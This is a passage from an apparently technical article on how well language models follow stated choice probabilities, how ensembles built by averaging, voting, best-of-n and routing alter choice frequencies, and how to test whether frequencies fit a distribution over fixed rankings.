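When the probabilities were unequal, most models chose the more likely letter. Gemma did so in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, across six temperatures. Nemotron favoured the letter that the instruction named first, choosing it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%. Qwen's answers varied more, but they didn't match the stated probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it chose the named letter about 18% of the time when the stated probability was 1%, and about 12% of the time when it was 10%.

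Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 reduced Qwen's average error across the nine probabilities from 17.6 percentage points to 9.1, but at 1.25 the error rose slightly to 9.5. Gemma's error stayed at about 18 points at every temperature. Nemotron's fell from 36.7 to 29.8 by a temperature of 1, still a larger error than always choosing the more likely letter would give.

Letting Qwen reason first doubled its error to 18.4 points. With reasoning, Qwen, Gemma, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter whenever the two letters had unequal probabilities, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model that always chose the more likely letter, and chose evenly between the two when each had a 50% probability, would have an error of 15.4 points. The six models' errors with reasoning ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 points.

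Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Each model could decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. The table gives average errors in percentage points for models that reasoned first.

| Model | Stated task, no tool | Stated task, tool | Game, no tool | Game, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
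| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 |

Even perfect randomising would show some error from chance, about 2.5 points for the hosted models and 1.3 for the open ones in the stated task, so all six did about as well as possible there with the tool. In the game, only Haiku came near the corresponding figure of 1.9. The game averages also overstate the models' performance, because they include the cases with a multiplier of 2, where the design guarantees an almost even split.

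Gemma used the tool in every stated-probability decision and followed the instructions almost perfectly. In the game, it used the tool in 98% of decisions at a multiplier of 2 but only 7% at the higher multipliers, so its error hardly changed even though it was able to randomise. In one reply, Gemma worked out that equilibrium meant flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

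### Correct frequencies without independent draws

Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row while seeing their earlier choices. Told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models chose the first letter in 49% to 55% of decisions. They did this by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48. An opponent who noticed the pattern could predict the next choice, so the right overall frequency doesn't show that a model is randomising.

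Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, saw something similar when a model gave more than one answer in one reply. Its second answer seemed to compensate for the first. They suggest that asking for many answers and keeping only the last may mean discarding too many to be worthwhile.

This may help to explain an apparently contrary result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), which calls generating samples a surprising strength of larger models and reports that in some cases their samples matched the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's. True random samples deviate from their target by chance, so if a model's samples regularly match it more closely than chance would produce, that suggests the model is filling quotas, as Gemma did.

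The failure with separate calls also occurs in a model older than Foster's. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, with 200 calls for each target distribution. Told to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30%, it answered "A" every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it always answered "B", so the instruction evidently affected its answers.

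In Jang and colleagues' example, the gap between the top two logits exceeded 14 on some targets. Turning such a gap into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allows at most 2. Nothing in the task made one letter better than the other, so the example is a reason not to treat logit gaps as strengths of preference. A near-certain choice may only mean that the model has settled on one reply as correct.

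Asking the model to reason didn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between either option's actual and intended frequency. The error averaged 0.52 with a plain instruction, 0.43 with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.48 when the model had to follow a sampling algorithm in its text. The algorithm needs a random number, and the model's own numbers were far from random. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. But when they asked the model to write out the intended distribution in one reply, the error was only 0.03.

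Training to follow instructions seems to make this worse. In three families of small open models, the average error rose from 0.19–0.20 before that training to 0.34–0.54 after it. The reason may be that the training rewards one best answer to each prompt, but Jang and colleagues did not isolate which part of the training was responsible.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) also found that models could describe probabilities but gave biased results when asked to flip a coin or roll a die. To correct this, it proposes a verbal form of rejection sampling, a standard method that draws candidates from one distribution and keeps only some, so that the ones kept follow another distribution.

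### Evidence of deliberate randomising

Some people choose to leave a decision to chance. Foster cites a 2017 experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee, at least once, to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. A person who preferred one lottery could have picked it for free, and an indifferent person could have picked either, so paying for the coin is hard to explain as a mistake or as indifference. Some subjects may have been paying to avoid making the decision, though. Most never paid, so the result doesn't show that people's inconsistent choices are usually deliberate. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* contrasts deliberate randomising with a rival explanation based on the strength of people's preferences.

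The best comparable evidence for language models is their use of the random-number tool. In the stated-probability task, each hosted model requested a number in all 1,080 of its decisions. In at least 1,066 of those, it chose the named letter exactly when the number was below the stated probability, and in the rest it followed an equivalent rule with the scale reversed. Sampler noise would not produce such a close match. But following an instruction to randomise is weaker evidence than paying for a coin, because it doesn't show that the model would choose to randomise without one. Haiku's behaviour in the game is stronger evidence, since it requested a number in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions although the prompt only said that the tool was available. Mentioning the tool may still have acted as a hint.

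A tester can separate the tool's randomness from the model's own sampling by recording the number the tool returns and replaying it in many runs. If the model is deliberately using the number to choose, the same number should give the same choice, and a number on the other side of the threshold should reverse it. Any variation that remains while the number is fixed comes from the model's sampling, which can also change the rule the model uses to turn the number into a choice.

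## Working out what an ensemble does to choice frequencies

Developers often ask several models the same question, or ask one model many times, and combine the replies into a single choice before the system acts. The rule for combining them can change choice frequencies as much as temperature does. It can also cause the ensemble to violate conditions for fixed preferences that each member satisfies alone. The examples below use members with known frequencies, so any new violation must come from the rule.

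### Averaging probabilities or logits

Suppose one model chooses "A" in the portfolio question with frequency 0.9 and another with frequency 0.2. A program that picks one of the two models at random for each call will choose "A" with frequency (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A program that averages the two probabilities and draws from the result will choose "A" with the same frequency, so nobody could tell from the answers which program produced them. If the program instead averages the probabilities and then takes the more probable letter, it will always choose "A".

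Averaging logits gives a different frequency. The first model's odds on "A" are 9 to 1 and the second's are 1 to 4, so

$$\frac{\ln 9+\ln 0.25}{2}=\ln 1.5, \qquad \frac{1.5}{1+1.5}=0.60$$

The result is higher than 0.55 because 0.9 is further from an even split in log-odds than 0.2 is, so a member that is almost certain has a large influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one member gives an option a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.5. Averaging the logits gives about 0.03, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.25. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a probability of exactly zero works as a veto. If top-p has discarded an option for one member before the program averages, the ensemble can never choose it.

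*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right rule depends on where the numbers come from. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several cases applies and each number is the probability in one case. Averaging log-odds is correct when, for example, both sources are repeating the same evidence. The argument concerns questions with a true answer. A choice between two portfolios may not have one, so the argument can't settle which rule better represents the ensemble's preference. But if the program draws one member at random, averaging the members' probabilities gives the correct probability of each choice.

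### Why a random draw preserves the fit

If every member of an ensemble fits a random utility model and the program picks a member at random, the ensemble's choices also fit a random utility model. Suppose the first member follows the ranking a-b-c with probability 0.8 and the second follows it with probability 0.4. If the program picks each member half the time, the ensemble follows a-b-c with probability 0.6. The same averaging gives the probability of every other ranking. The resulting distribution is the same for every menu because neither the members' distributions nor the odds of picking each member depend on the menu.

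Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, describe the choice frequencies that fit some distribution over rankings as a solid shape with flat faces. Each corner represents a chooser that always follows one ranking. Any weighted average of two points in the shape is also in the shape.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a decrease in one member can offset a violation in another. Suppose adding an option raises the frequency of option a from 0.5 to 0.6 in one member and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 in the other. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which satisfies regularity even though the first member violates it. A good fit for the ensemble is therefore weak evidence about its members.

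An ensemble that draws a member at random may not follow the Luce rule, even if every member does. Suppose it draws one of two members with equal probability. One has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a, b and c, and the other has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. When all three options are available, the ensemble chooses a with frequency 0.45 and b with frequency 0.10, so the odds of a over b are 4.5 to 1. Without c, the members choose a with frequencies of 0.89 and 0.50, and the ensemble's odds fall to about 2.3 to 1. Economists use such mixtures of Luce rules to describe populations whose members differ, and *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) defines them as mixed-logit models. A system may therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives only because it has more than one member.

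If every member of an ensemble follows a Luce rule, averaging their logits produces an ensemble that also follows one, with weights equal to the geometric means of the members' weights. But if the members fit other random utility models, the ensemble may not fit any random utility model.

| Chooser and menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member, {a, b} | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| First member, {a, b, c} | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
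| Second member, {a, b, c} | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Averaged logits, {a, b} | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Averaged logits, {a, b, c} | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In both members, c takes its share entirely from b, which is consistent with a distribution over rankings. The members differ on b and c, and averaging their logits lowers the share of options on which they differ. Adding c therefore raises the ensemble's frequency for a from 0.50 to 0.56, which violates regularity.

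As with reasoning texts, the guarantee fails if the menu affects which member answers. Suppose a router sends short menus to a model that prefers b to a, and long menus to a model that prefers a to every other option. The system never chooses a from {a, b} but always chooses it from {a, b, c}, which violates regularity.

### Voting among different rankings

Voting can produce choice frequencies that no distribution over rankings fits, even when every member has one fixed ranking and answers every question. Suppose three rankers follow a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Drawing one at random chooses a over b, b over c and c over a with frequency 2/3 each, as in the first section. If the program takes a majority vote instead, each of these choices wins by two votes to one, so the ensemble makes all three with certainty. No distribution over rankings can produce this result, because any single ranking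 agrees with at most two of the three choices.

This is Condorcet's paradox, which *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes as the failure of majority voting to guarantee a consistent order when there are three or more options. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings to show how a cycle can appear when a developer combines the verdicts of several raters, even if each rater is consistent. A tester who sees only the winner of each vote might conclude that the system has no stable preferences, when it actually combines three stable sets of preferences by voting.

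How often cycles occur depends on how the members disagree. If three voters each draw one of the six rankings of three options at random, a cycle occurs about 6% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. But real members rarely disagree at random. If three models differ only in their preferred level of risk, and each ranks portfolios by how close they are to that level, pairwise majority votes never form a cycle.

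*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in published results from a test of language models on 57 subjects. It treated the models as candidates and measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search covered every set of three measures and many models, so there were many chances to find a cycle in each subject. Still, the result suggests that a scorer built by letting several criteria vote can also produce cycles.

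### Majority over repeated samples

A program can also take a vote over repeated samples from one model. In self-consistency, the model reasons through a question several times, and the program returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, using 40 samples per problem.

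For a choice between two options, suppose each independent sample favours A with probability *p*. The probability that A wins a vote among an odd number *n* of samples is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If *p* is 0.6, A wins with probability 0.68 with five votes, 0.79 with fifteen and about 0.98 with 101. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) studies the limit of unlimited votes, where the most probable answer always wins and the choice is no longer random. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading probabilities, so a 51–49 split needs about a hundred times as many votes as a 60–40 split.

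Voting therefore resembles lowering the temperature. For a 60–40 split, five votes are equivalent to a temperature of 0.53 and fifteen to 0.31. The match is only approximate because the equivalent temperature depends on the split. For a 90–10 split, five votes correspond to 0.46. A tester who measures a frequency of 0.79 can't tell whether the model strongly favours A or the program has amplified a weak preference by voting.

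Voting amplifies position bias as well. In the earlier example, a model chose the safer portfolio 88% of the time when it came first and 23% of the time when it came second. If the program takes fifteen votes on one order, it will almost always choose the safer portfolio when that comes first and about 1% of the time when it comes second, which averages to about half across the two orders. If the program instead reshuffles the portfolios before every vote, the bias cancels out across the votes. Each vote then has a 0.56 probability of going to the safer portfolio, and the majority chooses it about two thirds of the time.

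### Near-copies and split votes

With more than two options, a vote can also violate regularity because similar options split their support. If 40% of samples are for a and 60% are for b, b wins a vote over many samples. If c, a near-copy of b, is then added and takes half of b's support, a wins with 40% against 30% each for b and c, even though both would still beat a in 60% of samples.

The individual samples behave exactly as in McFadden's example of the pony and the two bicycles, and a distribution over rankings can explain them. The vote winners behave differently. The table shows how often *a* wins the vote, with ties broken at random.

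| Votes | a from {a, b} | a from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

With five votes, adding c already makes a more likely to win. Increasing the number of votes lowers a's chance of winning when c is absent and raises it when c is present.

The same effect can make self-consistency work better than one might expect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a model that reaches the right answer only 30% of the time will still get it right by vote if its wrong answers are scattered. Scattered wrong answers split their vote, as b and c do. This helps in the mathematics problem, where the split hurts only wrong answers, but in the portfolio question it hurts a popular option because a competing option is similar.

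A program can avoid the problem by grouping near-copies before it counts, just as a tester adds up the counts for variant spellings of a label. But someone has to decide what counts as a copy, and two funds that differ only in their fees may be copies to one investor and not to another. A separate vote on each pair would also help here, since b and c would each beat a, but pairwise votes can form cycles.

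### Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* drafts and a scorer, usually a second model, picks the one with the highest score. An option that the model drafts 10% of the time, and that the scorer ranks first, wins whenever it appears in at least one draft. With five drafts, its choice frequency is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5=0.41$$

To find the frequencies of the other options, let $F_i$ be the probability that one draft contains option *i* or something the scorer ranks below it. The best draft is no better than *i* only if all *n* drafts are in that group, so

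$$P(i)=F_i^n-F_{i^-}^n$$

where $i^-$ is the next option down, and the second term is zero for the option at the bottom. Suppose the model drafts a, b and c with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scorer ranks them c-b-a. Best-of-5 chooses c with frequency 0.41, b with frequency 0.9⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.51, and a with frequency 0.6⁵ = 0.08. The model's usual first choice becomes the system's rarest one.

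The frequencies therefore depend on both how often the drafter produces each option and how the scorer ranks the options. With one draft, the scorer has no effect. As the number of drafts grows very large, the system almost always picks the scorer's top-ranked option, provided the drafter can produce it. Between these extremes, a tester would be wrong to attribute the frequencies to either model alone.

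Best-of-*n* can violate regularity too, even when the drafter follows a Luce rule and the scorer never changes its ranking. Suppose the scorer ranks the options a-b-c and the drafter gives them weights of 3, 2 and 5. From {a, b}, the system chooses b only if all five drafts are b, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or 1%. When c is available, it takes half the drafts, so a appears in fewer of them:

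| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, one draft | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| {a, b}, best of five | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| {a, b, c}, one draft | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| {a, b, c}, best of five | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Adding c raises the frequency of b from 1% to 14%. The scorer almost always rejects c, but c takes up drafts that would often have contained a. An option that the drafter produces often can thus change how often two other options are chosen relative to each other, even if it is rarely chosen itself. Giving the scorer the full menu instead of a set of drafts would remove the effect, at least when the menu is short enough to list.

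### How temperature and the number of samples interact

For a one-token choice with fixed logits, changing the temperature never changes which option gets the most votes in the long run. Lowering it always reduces the number of votes needed to identify that option. Tests on longer answers show a different pattern.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, tested small open models at temperatures from 0.1 upwards. Low temperatures gave the best accuracy with few samples, but higher temperatures became better as the number of samples increased. The table shows how far accuracy with 128 samples fell, on average, below each model's best at any temperature. They used majority votes for the mathematics problems and, for the programming problems, best-of-*n* with a scorer that ran each program's tests and therefore made no mistakes.

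| Temperature | Mathematics, majority vote | Programming, best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Best-of-*n* tolerates higher temperatures than a majority vote because it needs only one correct draft, whereas a vote needs the correct answer to be the most common. Results at low temperatures are poor in both columns because the samples are too alike. *CarBoN* (2025) found the same with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Extra samples added little to a majority vote at low temperatures, and accuracy fell sharply at a temperature of 1.6.

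The last section's distinction between token-level and answer-level temperature helps explain this. Lowering the token-level temperature can make the wrong final answer the most common one, as it did with New York and Boston, and adding more votes will not correct it. A higher temperature produces a wider range of reasoning, and voting can remove the extra noise.

These models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the best temperature may differ for larger ones. The effect can also be small. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a model that fills in text in several places instead of writing from left to right. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 improved the accuracy of self-consistency by 1.2 points on one mathematics test and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. A preference question has no accuracy to maximise, but the winner of a vote among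 reasoned answers may still depend on the temperature, so a tester should report both the temperature and the number of votes.

### Committees that fail together

The rise from 0.6 to 0.79 assumes independent votes. Two samples from one model on one prompt are independent, but voting may still not help on a typical question. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They measured how much two voters' errors tended to occur on the same questions, on a scale where 1 means the errors coincide as much as possible. For repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7, the median was 1.00. Taking the majority of three such samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

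The two facts are compatible. A model that chooses wrongly 99% of the time on one question and 1% of the time on another gives independent samples on each, but nearly all its errors fall on the first. Voting can change the result much only on questions where a model's samples are split between answers, and on most questions these models' samples were not split.

Using different models helps more, though less than one might hope. Between models from different families, Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6. For identical committee members that are each right with probability *p* and have correlation *ρ*, they give the error rate of an unlimited majority as

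$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.8 and *ρ* at 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14% and then stops falling, however many members join. Independent votes would have brought it to zero.

Larger committees gave similar results. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voted on 3,076 medical questions and scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, at about ten times the cost. The best committee, chosen after the answers were known, had four members and scored 89.4%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, well below the best member's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option, so the right answer was often in the minority.

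Komiyama and colleagues use a program that draws a model at random for each sample and then takes a vote. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, two models that scored 90.0% and 73.0% with unlimited votes reached 93.3% together. This shows that a weaker model can help if it fails on different problems, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over the better model is a single problem. They also prove that if the program takes only one sample, and so has no vote, always using the best model is the most accurate policy.

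All this evidence concerns questions with correct answers. For preferences, the correlations suggest that asking several models is a poor way to sample a range of views, since models from different companies may share the same tendencies. When nearly all the models agree, they may have learned the same preference from similar data.

### Routers compared with a random draw

A router tries to send each question to the model best suited to it. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a router's accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. The same limit applies to any vote. On a mixed set of questions, Chen's best single model scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The best of four real routers closed 9% of that gap, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing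 methods and found that many reached similar accuracy, far below a perfect router's.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a program that picked at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The researchers set the odds so that the random draw cost the same as the router. No router beat the random draw, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, but their own router didn't beat the random draw either. The router in *Scout Before You Route* (2026) did better. On six of nine datasets, it matched the accuracy of a random mix while spending between 15% and 47% less, and on the other three it tied with the mix.

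For choice frequencies, how a router decides matters more than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, whatever their difficulty. If a router reacts to the topic or format of a question, adding an option or rewording the menu may change which model answers. Picking the model at random with fixed odds avoids this and keeps whatever fit the ensemble's members have. A tester studying an ensemble's preferences can therefore often replace the router with a random draw with little loss of accuracy, but the results will then describe a different system from the one users interact with.

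### Fresh draws and draws that last

A program can draw a new member for every call or draw one at the start of a session and keep it. Single-choice frequencies are the same either way, but repeated choices are not. With members that choose "A" at 0.9 and 0.2, both programs choose it 55% of the time. If a tester asks twice in one session, two fresh draws give the same answer 50.5% of the time, since

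$$0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$$

If the program draws a member once and keeps it for both answers, the answers agree 82% of the time with the first member and 68% of the time with the second, for an average of 75%.

Suppose a tester asks programs built from the three rankers about all three pairs in one session. A program that keeps the same ranker throughout never produces a cycle, because one ranking decides all three answers. A program that draws a new ranker for each question produces a cycle in a third of sessions (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). A program that takes a majority vote produces a cycle every time. The first two programs have the same choice frequencies on every menu, so a tester who pools all the sessions can't tell a system with consistent preferences in each session from one whose preferences change between questions.

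McFadden's equivalence between one person who redraws preferences and a population of people with fixed ones fails here for the same reason. The experimenter can tell the two apart by questioning the same person twice. With an AI system, the tester has to know what counts as the same session. The tester should ask the second question in a separate conversation under the same account or session identifier, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it, or avoid repeating it, even if it has no lasting preference.

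Engineers have designed systems to draw a valuation and act on it. The best-known method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two medical treatments. The program keeps a probability distribution over each option's value. To choose, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw.

Suppose treatment A works half the time, and nothing is known about treatment B, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The program draws a success rate for B and chooses B if the rate is above 0.5, which happens half the time. After one patient recovers on B, higher success rates become more probable, and the chance of drawing one above 0.5 rises to 75%. The program now chooses B 75% of the time, which is also the probability that B is the better treatment, given the evidence.

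Each draw gives every treatment a value and so ranks them. As long as the program learns nothing new, the distribution over rankings is the same for every menu, so the program is literally a random utility model. But its goal is always to cure the patient. The rankings vary because the program is uncertain which treatment works, and they will settle on a single ranking as evidence accumulates. A tester has to switch learning off while measuring, or the distribution will change between menus.

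In its basic form, Thompson sampling draws a new valuation before every choice, which works badly when a reward depends on a series of choices. Suppose a program explores a corridor where the only reward is ten steps to the right, and each valuation it draws is equally likely to favor left or right. The program goes right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024 if it draws a new valuation at every step, but with probability 1/2 if it draws one at the start and follows it to the end.

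Bootstrapped value functions use this idea in larger problems. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from each action. Ian Osband and colleagues introduced Bootstrapped DQN in 2016 and tested it on video games. The program trains several value functions on different random selections of its past experience. Their estimates are similar for situations it has often met and differ for unfamiliar ones. At the start of each game, the program picks one value function at random and follows it until the game ends. Its choices within a game look like those of a player with firm preferences, but a tester who recorded only one choice from each of many games would see choices that look random and miss the consistency.

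## Testing whether frequencies fit a distribution over fixed rankings

Thompson sampling is a random utility model by design, but we can't assume in advance that a language model is one. A tester has to measure the model's choice frequencies on overlapping menus and check whether any distribution over fixed rankings could have produced them. Some tests need only choices between pairs of options, while the strictest need choices from every possible menu.

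### The triangle condition

Suppose a tester has measured choices from the three pairs that a, b and c can form, and let $P_{ab}$ be the frequency with which the system chooses a over b. If a distribution over rankings produced the choices, then

$$P_{ab}+P_{bc}+P_{ca}\le 2$$

This is the triangle condition. The statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" form a cycle, so at most two of them can be true in any single ranking. The total is an average of these counts over the rankings, so it can't exceed 2 either. The reverse cycle has the same limit, so every set of three options gives two conditions.

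If a system chooses a over b 80% of the time, b over c 80% of the time and c over a 45% of the time, the frequencies add up to 2.05. This is above the limit of 2, so they fail the test, even though the majority choices follow the order a-b-c. If 80% of the rankings put a above b and 80% put b above c, at least 60% must do both and therefore put a above c, but the system chooses a over c only 55% of the time.

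The majority choices in this example satisfy weak stochastic transitivity:

$$P_{ab}\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{bc}\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ imply } \ P_{ac}\ge\tfrac12$$

According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), this condition holds for all the options exactly when one can score them so that *a* scores at least as high as *b* whenever the system chooses *a* over *b* at least half the time. It tests whether one ranking describes the majority choices, while the triangle condition tests whether a mix of rankings can produce the frequencies themselves.

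Neither condition implies the other. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with frequency 2/3, the majorities form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. But the three frequencies add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy the triangle condition, and the equal mix of three rankings in the first section produces them.

A system can fail the triangle condition while following one ranking almost perfectly. If it always chooses a over b, always chooses b over c, and chooses a over c 90% of the time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2. With a 10% error rate on all three pairs, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, which passes. A failure can come from a few errors concentrated on one pair, so the tester should look at the frequencies before concluding that the system has no stable preferences.

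Song and colleagues also use versions of weak stochastic transitivity with higher thresholds, 0.75 and 0.9 instead of one half. As written, these conditions apply only when two of the frequencies reach the threshold, so a cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time satisfies both conditions even though it violates weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every pair to follow the same ranking at least 90% of the time.

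Passing a test with only three options is weak evidence, because three independent random frequencies between 0 and 1 would satisfy both triangle conditions two thirds of the time and weak stochastic transitivity three quarters of the time.

### Pairs among six or more options

Five options form ten sets of three, which give 20 triangle conditions. If all 20 hold, some distribution over rankings fits the pair frequencies. With six or more options, the frequencies can meet every triangle condition and still fit no such distribution.

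For example, suppose a system choosing among six options always picks d over b and c, e over a and c, and f over a and b, and splits every other pair evenly. All 40 triangle conditions hold. But no ranking it draws could put a above d and also b above e, because d is always above b and e is always above a, so the ranking would run from a to d to b to e and back to a. By the same argument, neither "a above d" nor "b above e" can occur together with "c above f". The three events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. But each has a probability of one half, for a total of 1.5, so no distribution over rankings fits these frequencies.

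Further inequalities could catch such cases, but the number needed soon becomes unmanageable as options are added. In 2017, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues knew of no complete list for more than seven options (*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*). A complete list for eight options would have at least 488,602,996 inequalities, although there are only 40,320 rankings.

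Searching the rankings directly is easier. Wasson and colleagues tested choices among seven moral principles, which have 5,040 possible rankings and 21 pairs. Their program searched for nonnegative weights on the rankings that summed to 1 and reproduced the choice frequencies for all 21 pairs. This is a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve exactly, apart from rounding. If no such weights exist, the frequencies don't fit any distribution over fixed rankings.

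### Regularity and the Block-Marschak inequalities

When the data include larger menus, the tester can also check regularity. If there are three options and the data cover all four menus, regularity is the strongest possible test, and any frequencies that satisfy it also satisfy the triangle condition.

With four or more options, frequencies can satisfy regularity on every menu without fitting any distribution over rankings, as top-k sampling did earlier. The Block-Marschak inequalities catch these cases by combining several menus. For an option *x* and a menu *D* that contains it, they require

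$$K(x,D)=\sum_{E\supseteq D}(-1)^{|E|-|D|}\,P(x,E)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $P(x,E)$ is the frequency with which the system chooses *x* from menu *E*, and $|E|$ is the number of options in *E*. The sum covers *D* and every larger menu that contains it, and the sign changes with each added option.

If a distribution over rankings produced the choices, $K(x,D)$ is the probability that *x* ranks above everything else in *D* and below everything outside it. The table gives the values of $K$ for option a, calculated from the frequencies in the first section, where a-b-c had probability 0.5, b-c-a had 0.3 and c-a-b had 0.2.

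| Quantity | Calculation | Place of a in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *K*(a, {a, b, c}) | 0.5 | First |
| *K*(a, {a, b}) | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | Second, behind c |
| *K*(a, {a, c}) | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Second, behind b |
| *K*(a, {a}) | 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3 | Last |

The middle two rows are regularity conditions, because their values can be negative only if adding an option raises a's frequency. In the last row, the calculation starts from 1 and subtracts the probability of the rankings in which a beats b and of those in which a beats c. This twice subtracts the probability of the rankings in which a beats both, so the calculation adds it back once.

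A case with four options shows what regularity can miss. Suppose the system chooses d half the time from any pair that includes it, 30% of the time from any three options and 5% of the time from all four. The other options share the remaining frequency equally on every menu. Adding an option never raises any frequency, so regularity holds. But the probability that d ranks above a and below both b and c would have to be

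$$K(d,\{a,d\})=0.50-0.30-0.30+0.05=-0.05$$

d would have to beat a in 50% of rankings, both a and b in 30%, both a and c in 30%, and all three in only 5%. It would then beat a and at least one of b and c in 30% + 30% − 5% = 55% of rankings, which is more than the 50% in which it beats a.

### Why the inequalities are sufficient

Block and Marschak showed that every random utility model satisfies these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. If the frequencies from every menu are known and no Block-Marschak quantity is negative, some distribution over rankings produces all of those frequencies. Chang and colleagues describe a later proof in which Samuel Fiorini treats the quantities as a flow through a network, which makes the result easier to see.

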